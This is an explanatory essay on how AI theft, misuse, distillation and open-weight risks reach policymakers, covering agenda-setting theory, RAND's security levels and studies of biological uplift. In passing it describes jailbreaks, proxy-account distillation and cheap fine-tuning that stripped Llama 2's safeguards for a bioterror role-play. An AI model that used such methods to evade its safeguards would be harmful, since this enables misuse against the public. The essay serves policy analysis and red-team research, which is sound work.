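# How AI security and misuse risks are communicated to policymakers, and what sets policymakers' priorities

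## Who warns governments about AI, and how issues reach the top of an agenda

AI security and misuse risks are the dangers that someone will steal an AI model, use one to do deliberate harm, or publish one in a form that nobody can withdraw. Researchers, AI companies, campaigners and government testers warn ministers, legislators and civil servants about these dangers, and these officials have to rank them against one another and against every other issue they handle. Their response depends partly on the evidence and partly on how governments handle problems in general, so the subject draws on political science and the psychology of risk as well as computer science.

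Two events in 2023 gave the warnings an official audience. World leaders met at Bletchley Park in England for an AI Safety Summit and asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which ordered, among other things, a study of AI models that anyone can download. President Trump has since revoked the order. The second edition of the assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*, came out in February 2026 and describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems gain abilities quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Officials who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for firm data may leave society exposed. Many of the people warning governments are therefore asking them to spend money or pass laws before the harm has happened.

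### Theft, misuse and open release

An AI model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's service and get answers back, without ever having a copy of the weights. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer can't recall it or enforce its safeguards.

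Theft is a concern for closed models. An intruder in a developer's network could copy the weights of its best model to a server abroad, and the developer, which still has its own copy, may not notice for months. The thief can run the model unmonitored and retrain it to drop its refusals. Protection against theft and tampering is called model security. A leak has much the same result as a break-in. Early in 2023 Meta shared a language model with approved researchers, and by March somebody had put the weights online. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) cites press coverage of that leak in the study that the executive order required. Distillation, which is easy to confuse with theft, means training one model on the outputs of another. It copies some of the other model's abilities without taking the weights, and requires only access to the service.

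Misuse risk is the risk that people use a model to do deliberate harm, especially through cyberattacks or biological weapons. A criminal group might open an ordinary account and ask a closed model to write code for breaking into a hospital's computers. The developer will have trained the model to refuse, so the group will look for a jailbreak, a way to get around the model's safeguards. Some services also let customers fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples, and NTIA notes that this can also strip safeguards from a closed model. The developer still has some control because it can close the account and fix the weakness.

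The two main misuse warnings rest on different kinds of evidence. On cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups associated with states already use AI tools, relying on security analyses by the AI companies themselves. On biological weapons, they report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Failing to rule out a risk is weaker evidence than finding one, and an official who hears both warnings in one meeting could easily miss the difference.

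Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot withdraw them or see what users do with them. A hostile user can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning and share the altered version. In December 2023 the French company Mistral AI published its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, which passes files directly between users' computers, so there was no central server to shut down. NTIA notes, however, that a public file can still be obscure, a point the code-hosting company GitHub made to the agency. It adds that the largest models tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal takedown demands may still have some effect.

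How much an open release matters depends on its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. NTIA counts closed models and ordinary internet search among those tools.

The risks overlap. If a thief posts a stolen closed model online, it becomes an open-weight model without its developer's consent, and people can misuse it in every way the service used to block. But the remedies have little in common. Guarding servers is a job for security engineers and perhaps intelligence agencies, policing accounts is a job for the company that runs the service, and a rule on publishing weights restricts people who have done nothing wrong.

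### Speakers and channels

Company staff, industry lobbyists, think tanks, academics, campaign groups and government testers all speak to officials about these risks. Most of these groups were represented in NTIA's consultation on open-weight models. Respondents included Microsoft, Meta, GitHub, the data company Databricks, the US Chamber of Commerce and the software trade body BSA. A group of academics around Rishi Bommasani, civil-society organisations such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also replied. Nearly all of those the agency quotes endorsed marginal risk as the standard, but they disagreed on policy. Databricks wanted open weights allowed "even at the frontier level", while the Center for Democracy & Technology asked only for a fair comparison with closed models and existing technology.

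Some warnings about AI come from inside government. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test AI models, so their staff can tell ministers things that no outsider knows. They also make it harder to separate the people who give warnings from the people who receive them. UK AISI supplies part of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of the report's advisory panel, and its industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The report's independent writers have full discretion over its content and make no policy recommendations. Still, Kanishka Narayan, the British minister who praises the report in its foreword, belongs to the department whose officials helped to produce it.

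Companies' warnings are also hard to judge because companies know the most about their own models and stand to gain or lose from the remedy. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review of agenda-setting research, reports the argument of Khanal and colleagues that large technology companies now act as "super policy entrepreneurs". On this view, they pick which problems officials hear about, offer their own products as the answer, and pay for lobbying and research that support both. A company with an interest in the remedy may still be right about the risk, but officials need another way to check its claim. For results from inside a laboratory, a government tester is often the only one available.

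The channels for warning governments about AI differ in how public they are. Testimony to a legislature is public and usually on the record, so speakers address the press and their rivals as well as the committee. Consultation responses are also public, but hardly anyone reads them except the officials in charge and other lobbyists. In a classified briefing, intelligence officers or cleared company staff can describe an actual intrusion, but nobody outside the room can check what they said. A demonstration lets officials watch a model do something alarming, such as breaking into a test network. Published reports reach the most readers and include the most caveats. Private meetings with lobbyists leave little record beyond a diary entry, and disclosure rules don't always require one.

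Anyone who studies warnings through documents will see testimony, consultations and reports but miss the briefings that may have mattered more. People who warn governments also choose which institutions to approach. Political scientists call it venue shopping when someone takes an issue to whichever committee, agency, court or level of government seems most sympathetic.

Along with a venue, speakers choose a frame. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that defines what the problem is, who causes it and which remedies make sense. For example, an open-weight release can be presented as helping hostile states, as limiting the power of a few large companies, or as ordinary scientific publishing. Export controls make sense only under the first frame.

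### Attention, belief, stated priority and action

Agenda-setting is the process by which some issues get officials' attention and others do not. People who claim that a warning "worked" often mean only that it got this attention. A warning can have at least four outcomes, and one can occur without the others.

Policymakers can pay attention to an AI risk without believing it is likely, and can call it a priority without acting on it. For example, a legislator might hear a briefing on the theft of model weights and raise the matter at a hearing the next week, while privately doubting that such a theft is likely. If her party then publishes an AI strategy with model security at the top of the list, the issue has become a stated priority. The legislature acts only if it later votes money for security inspections. Researchers measure attention by counting speeches and hearings, belief by surveys,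 stated priority by reading strategies, and action by reading budgets and statutes, and a result from one of these methods can't substitute for a result from another.

Officials can also act on a risk without believing it is serious. NTIA officials studied open weights because an executive order required it, whatever they thought of the danger. Companies, meanwhile, can state a priority that no law enforces. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models, and note that most such measures remain voluntary. An organisation's stated priority, which is what it says matters most, can differ from its revealed priority, which is what its money, staff, rules and decisions show.

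Research on other subjects suggests that the biggest losses come late in this sequence. Signé describes two models of what happens after an issue gets onto the agenda. Herweg and colleagues separate an "agenda window", in which a problem and a proposal come together, from a "decision window", in which vetoes and party numbers determine whether the proposal passes. Øvald goes further and argues that the agenda window usually produces only a commitment to do something, and that the bargaining comes later. If Øvald is right, the difficult bargaining over AI theft would usually begin after a minister has promised to act.

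In a study of AI and the US Congress that Signé summarises, Schiff found that public discussion of AI on social media influenced attention in Congress only when it concerned the economy. Public discussion of AI ethics had no such influence, even though legislators were giving ethics more attention overall. This evidence concerns public opinion rather than expert warnings, but it suggests that members of Congress listen for what they already care about.

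### Theories of how agendas change

The most widely used account of how issues reach the agenda comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who studied health and transport policy in Washington for his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon divided policymaking into three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, only a few of many competing conditions get noticed. In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions, often over years, and revise one another's ideas until they become acceptable. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups, party positions and the national mood. Policy changes markedly when the streams meet during a policy window, a short period in which officials notice a problem, have a workable solution available and see a reason to adopt it.

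Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who invest time and money in making the streams meet. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) explains that they usually develop a solution first and then wait for a problem to attach it to, because attention shifts between issues much faster than anyone can design a policy. Kingdon compared them to "surfers waiting for the big wave", since they have limited power over the timing.

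For AI, this implies that a warning alone achieves little. If a campaigner alarms a committee about stolen weights but has no draft standard for protecting them, the committee will probably have moved on before a draft is ready. It also implies that the three AI risks should fare differently. Companies and trade bodies told NTIA in writing that they opposed or doubted restrictions on open weights, and organised opposition of that sort closes policy windows. A proposal to protect closed weights from theft would place fewer demands on people who publish models openly, so on Kingdon's account it should pass more easily, unless the cost of the security creates opponents.

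Kingdon's framework is weak at prediction because almost any episode fits it afterwards. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's work or later chapters on it, but only 334 that applied the framework. They acknowledge the complaint that scholars define and measure its main concepts inconsistently. A fair test has to specify in advance which signs show that a policy window is open. Signé reports one such set from Cairney and Zahariadis: a sudden change in an indicator or a focusing event, a proposal that is technically feasible and affordable, and limited organised opposition.

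Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones started from the same limits on attention. Their theory of punctuated equilibrium holds that most policy barely changes for long periods and then, in a few cases, changes a great deal at once. Policy stays stable when a settled group controls both how an issue is defined and who has access to the institutions that decide it, an arrangement called a policy monopoly. It changes when outsiders get into those institutions or take the issue to different ones. Cairney and Jones note that, unlike in Kingdon's account, a solution need not develop slowly among specialists if it reaches a venue with no commitment to existing policy. On this theory, spending need not rise in step with the number of warnings, because many warnings may produce no visible change before new people take over the issue and policy shifts suddenly.

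The theory also covers the gap between what officials say and what governments enact and fund. True, Jones and Baumgartner, in *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory*, attribute most of the pattern in policy outputs to institutional friction, the resistance that institutions add between the public's priorities and what government does. A minister can change a speech overnight, but changing a budget takes votes and signatures from people who may not have heard the warning, so laws and budgets should lag behind speeches and then move in larger jumps.

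The lurch often has a trigger, and one candidate is a focusing event, a sudden, visible event that draws officials' attention to a problem. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a later overview of the idea, applies the term to events that are sudden, rare and harmful. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Thomas Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents. He found that most such events change the leading issues in their field, and that interest groups then fight to widen the issue or contain it. This attention does not always lead to action. According to Birkland's *After Disaster*, a book on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over who should clean up spills and how. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete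 results. Its effects were intangible, and the politics of nuclear power were already polarised.

The theft of an AI model's weights resembles Three Mile Island more than the *Exxon Valdez* because it causes no visible damage. The owner still has the file, and any harm may turn up years later in an attack that nobody can trace to the theft. A cyberattack that shuts hospitals has visible victims, but investigators may struggle to show how much an AI model contributed. According to Signé, an event's effect depends on how clear its causes and harms are, on existing public interest, and on whether organised groups are ready to use it. The theory is less useful when a company announces an alarming test result and no one has yet been harmed.

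The Copenhagen School of security studies, whose leading text is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, defines securitisation as presenting an issue as a threat to national survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. The threat need not really endanger the state's survival. If a speaker succeeds in presenting it that way, the issue gets more attention than its size alone would justify and is no longer handled through normal political bargaining. Later scholars, often grouped as the Paris School, found that surveillance tools and administrative habits also turn issues into security matters, without any dramatic speech. If AI risks follow this course, decisions about models would probably pass from commerce and science ministries to security agencies, and more of the evidence would become secret.

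### Dread, unfamiliarity and neglected odds

Political theories explain when officials can act, while psychologists have studied why some dangers alarm people more than others that kill more of them. In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic found from people's own judgements of hazards that two qualities explain much of how risky a hazard seems. One is dread, which grows when a hazard seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The other is unfamiliarity, which is greater when a hazard is new, hard to observe or slow to show its effects. An engineered pandemic started with a chatbot's help scores high on both, while email fraud scores low, whether or not it involves AI.

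Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that when a possible outcome stirs strong emotion, people attend to how bad it would be and largely stop attending to how likely it is. His main evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked what people would pay to avoid a $20 penalty or a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer for the penalty rose from $1 when its probability was 1% to $18 when it was 99%. For the shock, the median rose only from $7 to $10.

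His own experiment gave a less tidy result. Sunstein asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, varying the odds and the vividness of the description:

| Cancer risk | Mean payment, plain description | Mean payment, gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71.25 | $132.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194.44 | $241.30 |

A tenfold rise in risk increased the average payment by 173% with the plain description and by 81% with the gruesome one. He had predicted a smaller increase with the gruesome description, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, and he calls the result inconclusive.

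FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat work from Rottenstreich and Hsee's paper. That attempt, by Klein and colleagues in 2018, failed, finding a small effect in the opposite direction. It covered attractive outcomes and did not test the shock experiment, so it weakens confidence in the paper more than it refutes the finding about fear. These experiments also recorded hypothetical payments by members of the public and students. Sunstein expects experts to pay closer attention to probability, but warns that agencies can neglect it too, especially under public pressure. In a follow-up, *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), he argues that people often worry more about terrorism than about statistically larger everyday risks, and that the legal system frequently responds to that worry.

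Invented figures show how this could reorder a government's list:

| Invented harm | How often | Loss each time | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted fraud | 200,000 cases a year | $2,000 | $400 million |
| AI-assisted biological attack | 1 chance in 1,000 each year | $100 billion | $100 million |

Judged by expected loss, fraud deserves four times as much concern as the attack. But suppose an official has just heard a vivid account of the attack, and its 1 in 1,000 chance feels to her like 1 in 100. She would then treat the attack as a loss of $1 billion a year and put it at the top of the list.

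Whether she has made a mistake depends on the yearly chance of an attack, which nobody knows. The two harms have equal expected losses if that chance is 1 in 250. If experts' estimates run from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the expected loss from an attack runs from $1 billion down to $10 million, which is too wide a range to settle which harm ranks higher. Sunstein allows that people who cannot assign probabilities at all might do well to focus on the worst case. Some scholars also hold that dread, unfairness and lack of consent are proper reasons to rank a danger higher. Sunstein accepts part of that argument but thinks neglect of probability explains much of the disagreement between the public and experts. So we can't tell from the ranking alone whether an official who puts biological attack first is neglecting probability, hedging sensibly against ignorance, or acting on values that expected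 losses leave out.

### Predictions

- Kingdon's streams: a warning leads to action where a workable proposal already exists and politicians have a motive to adopt it. Without those, it wins attention at most.
- Punctuated equilibrium: money and law barely move through many warnings, then jump, usually after new people or institutions take over the issue.
- Institutional friction: speeches and strategies change earlier and more smoothly than budgets and statutes.
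- Focusing events: an incident changes priorities when its damage is visible, its cause is clear and organised groups are ready to use it. A quiet theft of weights will seldom qualify.
- Securitisation: where officials accept the language of national survival, decisions move to security agencies and exceptional measures follow, whatever the measured size of the risk.
- Dread and unfamiliarity: officials rank biological and large cyber catastrophes above commoner harms such as fraud.
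- Probability neglect: a vivid worst case moves officials more than a statement of the odds, and changing the odds makes little difference to their response.

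## Documents: how the theft of AI models is presented to governments

People who want governments to guard AI models against theft cannot point to a disaster caused by a stolen model, so they have to rely on written arguments. Much of their vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* by RAND (2024), a non-profit US policy research organisation. The report sets out what it would take to protect a leading model's weights from attackers of different strengths.

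### Why stolen weights might be a national security problem

At its strongest, the case runs like this:

1. A model's weights hold most of what its developer paid for. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra.
2. A thief skips those costs. He needs computing power and the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights. In 2024 RAND put the computing cost of running a leading model at under half a cent for about 750 words.
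3. The developer's controls do not travel with the file, and the developer cannot get it back.
4. Future models may give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and then a theft endangers people who never dealt with the company.
5. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security, while some of the likely thieves are states. RAND cites testimony in which the FBI's director implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers.
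6. The strongest defences take years to build, so a government that waits for proof of a theft will start too late.

Few people would dispute that a copied model runs without its owner's safeguards. The forecast about dangerous abilities and the assumption that the thief gains much are easier to challenge. As with open release, marginal risk matters, because a stolen model adds little if the thief could download one nearly as good. A single answer costs little to generate, but running a model for millions of users is expensive and takes large numbers of advanced chips. A stolen model is worth most to a state that has the chips but lags well behind in AI, or to a small group that wants one dangerous answer and doesn't need many chips to get it.

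### A ladder of attackers

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen of them worked at leading AI companies and six were government security specialists, so the people whom the framework would judge had a large part in shaping it. The researchers sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, then defined five security levels (SLs) by the class of attacker that each should stop:

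| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Tight limits on access, software that makes copying hard |
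| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network, with protection like that for top-secret material |

The report also lists 38 ways to steal the weights, in nine groups. They include exploiting unpatched software, stealing passwords, compromising suppliers, bribing staff and physically breaking in. The experts rated how feasible each was for each class of attacker. By their ratings, eight are probably beyond the three weakest classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. Defending well against one kind of attack doesn't protect against the others, so a company with a well-defended network can still lose its model if somebody leaves a copy on a poorly guarded machine.

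The ladder suits government readers because a minister can say whether a company's model ought to withstand criminals or a foreign intelligence service, even if she can't judge whether the company manages its encryption keys properly. RAND points out that general security standards increasingly let each organisation set its own requirements. This works when only the organisation stands to lose, but companies can end up with very different ideas of adequate protection. Several AI companies had promised, in voluntary policies, to match their security to the danger of their models. RAND found that these policies lacked concrete security plans, and it offered the ladder as a rough blueprint.

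A single number can also hide disagreement. RAND's experts largely agreed about the first two levels but split over the top two. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A legislator who writes "SL4" into a bill is relying on a disputed level, probably without knowing it. RAND did not intend the levels as a compliance standard, and they don't specify which models need which protection. Many of the experts believed that organisations already had much of the lower levels in place, but that would need to be confirmed by inspection.

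In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Anyone who accepts that judgement and thinks a model needs SL5 also accepts that those agencies will probably have a role inside a private company.

In July 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) made the main extension to the ladder by applying the same five classes of attacker to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. It drew on 20 experts, mostly through a workshop in May 2025, and identified 44 routes by which know-how can escape. Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, while a stolen training method can improve every model he builds afterwards, but only if he has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Know-how is also harder to protect, since a researcher can give it away in a conversation,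 and protecting it at the highest levels could mean restricting where staff travel and whom they talk to. The paper does not estimate the damage from any particular theft, so officials still have to guess how much protection is worth buying.

Legislators have adopted parts of this vocabulary. On 29 April 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage. According to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026), they asked Amazon how it vets and monitors staff with privileged access, how many Chinese nationals it employs, and how many of those can access the weights, directly or indirectly. RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a serious risk, but their category includes disgruntled employees of any nationality. By asking for a count of Chinese nationals, the senators presented part of a general security problem as one about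 China.

### From stolen weights to copied outputs

The week before, the White House had moved the discussion to "adversarial distillation". On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent government departments a memorandum on the subject, known as NSTM-4. In it he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. According to his description, quoted in Asia Times, the campaigns avoid detection by using tens of thousands of proxy accounts and use jailbreaks to expose proprietary information. Kratsios conceded that the resulting models do not match the original's full performance.

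Companies made the accusation before the government did. OpenAI made it in a February letter to US lawmakers, and Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories the same month (Michigan Public, 2026). Anthropic counted 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to The Next Web. Kratsios later repeated the accusation with the government's authority and referred to the government's own information. In Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a lawyer who favours sanctions on the laboratories acknowledges that the public debate has relied on disclosures by the targeted companies. He adds that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any Chinese laboratory's work. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the memo as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially its open models.

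Some coverage treated distillation as a break-in. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described foreign entities cracking into American networks, although Kratsios had described accounts and jailbreaks. Congress has also blurred the terms. The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which uses "theft" in its title for extracting a model's abilities through its service. The bill would require the government to identify the companies responsible, publish a list of them and consider trade restrictions, and it would authorise sanctions.

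The confusion matters because most remedies for theft do nothing about distillation. Moving a model's weights to an isolated, guarded facility doesn't stop a distiller from querying the public service, which the developer has to keep open for its customers. Checking the identity of account holders won't stop an employee from copying a file. Sanctions may deter a commercial laboratory that needs foreign customers and suppliers, but they are much less likely to deter an intelligence service.

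Theft and distillation overlap somewhat. RAND lists distillation among its 38 routes to theft, and its third security level includes limits on the number of queries per set of login details. Chip controls could hinder thieves and distillers, since running a stolen model at scale and training an imitation both take computing power. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from a US think tank, urges the White House to address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

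Open release is a third policy problem, because the developer gives the weights away deliberately:

| | Theft | Distillation | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the recipient gets | The model itself | Answers, from which to train an imitation | The model itself |
| How | Break-in, insider or supplier | Accounts on the developer's service, often false ones | Public download |
| Remedies that fit | Isolated storage, vetting, counter-intelligence | Account checks, query limits, shared warnings, sanctions | Tests or conditions before release |
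| Main difficulty | Cost, lost productivity and weak detection | Telling distillers from customers | Restricting lawful publishers, with no recall afterwards |

Kratsios made four nonbinding promises about distillation: the government would share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Coordination raises a legal problem that guarding weights does not, because it involves competitors exchanging details of suspicious accounts. Just Security reports that uncertainty over antitrust rules has limited such sharing, and argues for official guidance like the 2014 statement from US agencies on sharing cybersecurity information.

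In July 2026, Kratsios alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot planned to publish within days. Hamit (2026) reports in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against foreign companies that take American intellectual property. Some experts doubted that Fable could have been the main source of Kimi K3's abilities, because the two models came out so close together. Even if Kratsios was right, sanctions on Moonshot could not remove copies of Kimi K3 that people had already downloaded.

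Two days after the allegation, Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, reported on an open letter from large American companies urging policymakers not to restrict open weights too soon. A government can punish covert distillation without restricting open release, but the two are hard to separate politically when both issues involve the same Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) addressed both issues together in its November report on Chinese models.

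### Khanna's two frames

Representative Ro Khanna brought the discussion back to weights on 30 September 2026 with letters to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Khanna represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China. Reuters saw the letters. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of the Reuters story, that Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to the weights, and asked what security measures the companies had in place.

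The letters combine two warnings about who might steal a model. Khanna warned that a hostile non-state group could use a stolen advanced model to endanger all of humanity, and that China could erase the American lead in AI with one click. Better security is the remedy for both, so colleagues who worry only about China can support the same request as those who worry only about catastrophe.

The frames diverge when the subject changes from security to the speed of AI development. IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* reports that, on the same day, Khanna wrote to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot that neither country wins if humans lose control of AI. He had earlier asked them to join American laboratories in slowing development, and he now argued that their refusals strengthened the case for a binding treaty. Someone who cares mainly about the American lead may see a slowdown as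 giving up that lead.

The claim about one click is also overstated. The theft of a working copy of one model could be a serious loss, but China would still need chips to run the model widely and know-how to build the next one. The claim is more plausible if the stolen model can do much of the research for its successor.

Khanna presented theft as a threat to survival, which in the Copenhagen School's terms is the language of securitisation. But he asked for information, an ordinary part of congressional oversight. As a senior member of the minority party, he could not compel the companies to answer, and none of them had commented when Reuters published its story.

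### What the lack of known thefts shows

The data Khanna requested are the weakest part of the case. Alper notes that few thefts of weights by malicious actors are publicly known. RAND counted one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two. The two are the Meta model that somebody posted online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. RAND does not attribute either leak to a foreign intelligence service.

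Sceptics can take this record at face value. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and RAND itself expects that size to make theft easier to monitor or prevent. The distillation campaigns also suggest that the laboratories behind them did not have Claude's weights, since a laboratory that did would have little need to question Claude through thousands of false accounts. On this reading, attackers have found easier ways to get what they want, and governments should focus on countering those.

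Security researchers reply that the thefts that matter most are the least likely to become public. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. An intelligence service that stole a model's weights might also keep them from its country's commercial laboratories, which would then continue distilling.

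The absence of publicly known thefts is decent evidence against frequent, clumsy theft but poor evidence against a few careful operations, and a single theft of a sufficiently dangerous model could do serious harm. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose one theft in five becomes public, independently of the others. The chance that 20 thefts all stayed secret would be about 1% (0.8^20), but for three thefts it would be 51%. If only one theft in 20 became public, even 20 thefts would have a 36% chance of all staying secret.

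The researchers' reply also has a weakness, because there would be the same silence whether thefts were being kept secret or not happening at all. Outsiders can't check what RAND's interviewees know from classified work. The answers Khanna asked for would help only partly, since companies can report only the attempts they have noticed. Past thefts are also a poor guide to future ones if models are becoming more valuable to steal. Officials could learn more by having skilled testers try to take the weights, as RAND recommends from SL4 upwards. The tests would show whether a foreign intelligence service could steal them, though not whether one already had.

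## Documents: how the risks of open-weight models are presented

A company that publishes a model's weights usually announces it, and anyone can then test the model. People who warn about open release therefore have more to show officials than people who warn about theft, which is secret. Those who warn about open release have disagreed about which danger matters most. In 2023 the leading warning was about bioterrorism. By 2025 Washington was treating open weights mainly as a contest with China. In mid-2026 cyberattack became the most pressing worry, although the contest with China continued.

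### A pandemic virus and an uncensored model

In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) used an experiment to argue that open-weight models could help bioterrorists. They asked 17 people around Boston, from complete novices to graduate students in synthetic biology, to play bioterrorists and find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. They chose that virus because most people now have some immunity to its descendants. The participants asked openly malicious questions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 and a "Spicy" version without its safeguards. Removing the safeguards cost about $200, compared with the several million dollars Meta had spent training the original.

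The original model almost always refused to help, while the Spicy version nearly always tried. No participant gathered everything they needed in the one to three hours available, although one came very close.

Gopal and colleagues were mainly worried about later models. They treated Llama 2's refusals as a proxy for perfect safeguards on a future model, and argued that anyone could remove those safeguards just as cheaply. They conceded that openly releasing the models of 2023 arguably did not yet do more harm than good, but wrote that releasing future models would. They proposed a law making developers who released a model's weights, or failed to protect them from theft, pay for any catastrophe above a set size that anyone caused with the model. Developers would also have to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to find out how dangerous each model was.

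The main criticism is that the experiment had no baseline group using the internet without the models. It showed that safeguards can be removed cheaply, but not how much the model added. Gopal and colleagues replied that the information was already accessible, and that a model makes it easier to judge whether a plan could work. If so, more people might try, but their experiment didn't measure that.

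### What a model adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the complaint about baselines into a method. Their 25 authors included staff of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, companies that publish or host open models. They set out six steps for judging marginal risk:

1. Say who would misuse the model, with what resources and how.
2. Establish how much of that harm already happens without open models.
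3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Show what open models add, given those harms and defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applies its six-step framework for assessing risk to seven studies of misuse and finds six incomplete, including the one by Gopal and colleagues. The paper stresses that an incomplete study may still be sound, but can't by itself show that open models add to the risk.

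Their own preliminary analyses found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual pictures of real people, which open image models had made much easier to create. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, but this assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers, and that the balance between the two would not change dramatically as models improved.

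The estimated marginal risk of a new open model can depend heavily on the baseline. The model may add a lot of risk compared with an internet search, less compared with a closed model that users can jailbreak, and almost none compared with an equally capable open model from last month. A government that always used the last comparison could approve a long series of releases, each slightly more capable than the one before, without finding a significant marginal risk.

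Later studies of biological risk included the comparison group that earlier work lacked. In 2024, Mouton and colleagues at RAND published a red-team study, in which people play the attacker. Kapoor and colleagues cite it as one of two studies that found language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. They add that access to information may not be the main barrier to such an attack.

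*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is much better evidence than the Boston experiment, because the trial was randomised and participants had to do the work rather than plan it. It is strong evidence against the claim that those models turned novices into competent laboratory workers.

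The trial can't rule out a smaller effect on a rare outcome. In a hypothetical trial with 75 people in each group, if four finished the work without a model and eight finished with one, the success rate would have doubled, but the difference would not be statistically significant. The trial also can't show what newer models do, how much they help people who already have training, or whether they lead more people to try.

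An invented example shows why those gaps matter. Imagine ten serious attempts at a biological attack each year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and a loss of $1 trillion if one succeeds. Now suppose somebody publishes a model that raises the chance to 2 in 10,000:

| | Attempts a year | Chance that each succeeds | Chance of an attack succeeding in a year | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
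| Without the model | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | about 0.1% | $1 billion |
| With the model | 10 | 2 in 10,000 | about 0.2% | $2 billion |
| With the model, and more people trying | 20 | 2 in 10,000 | about 0.4% | $4 billion |

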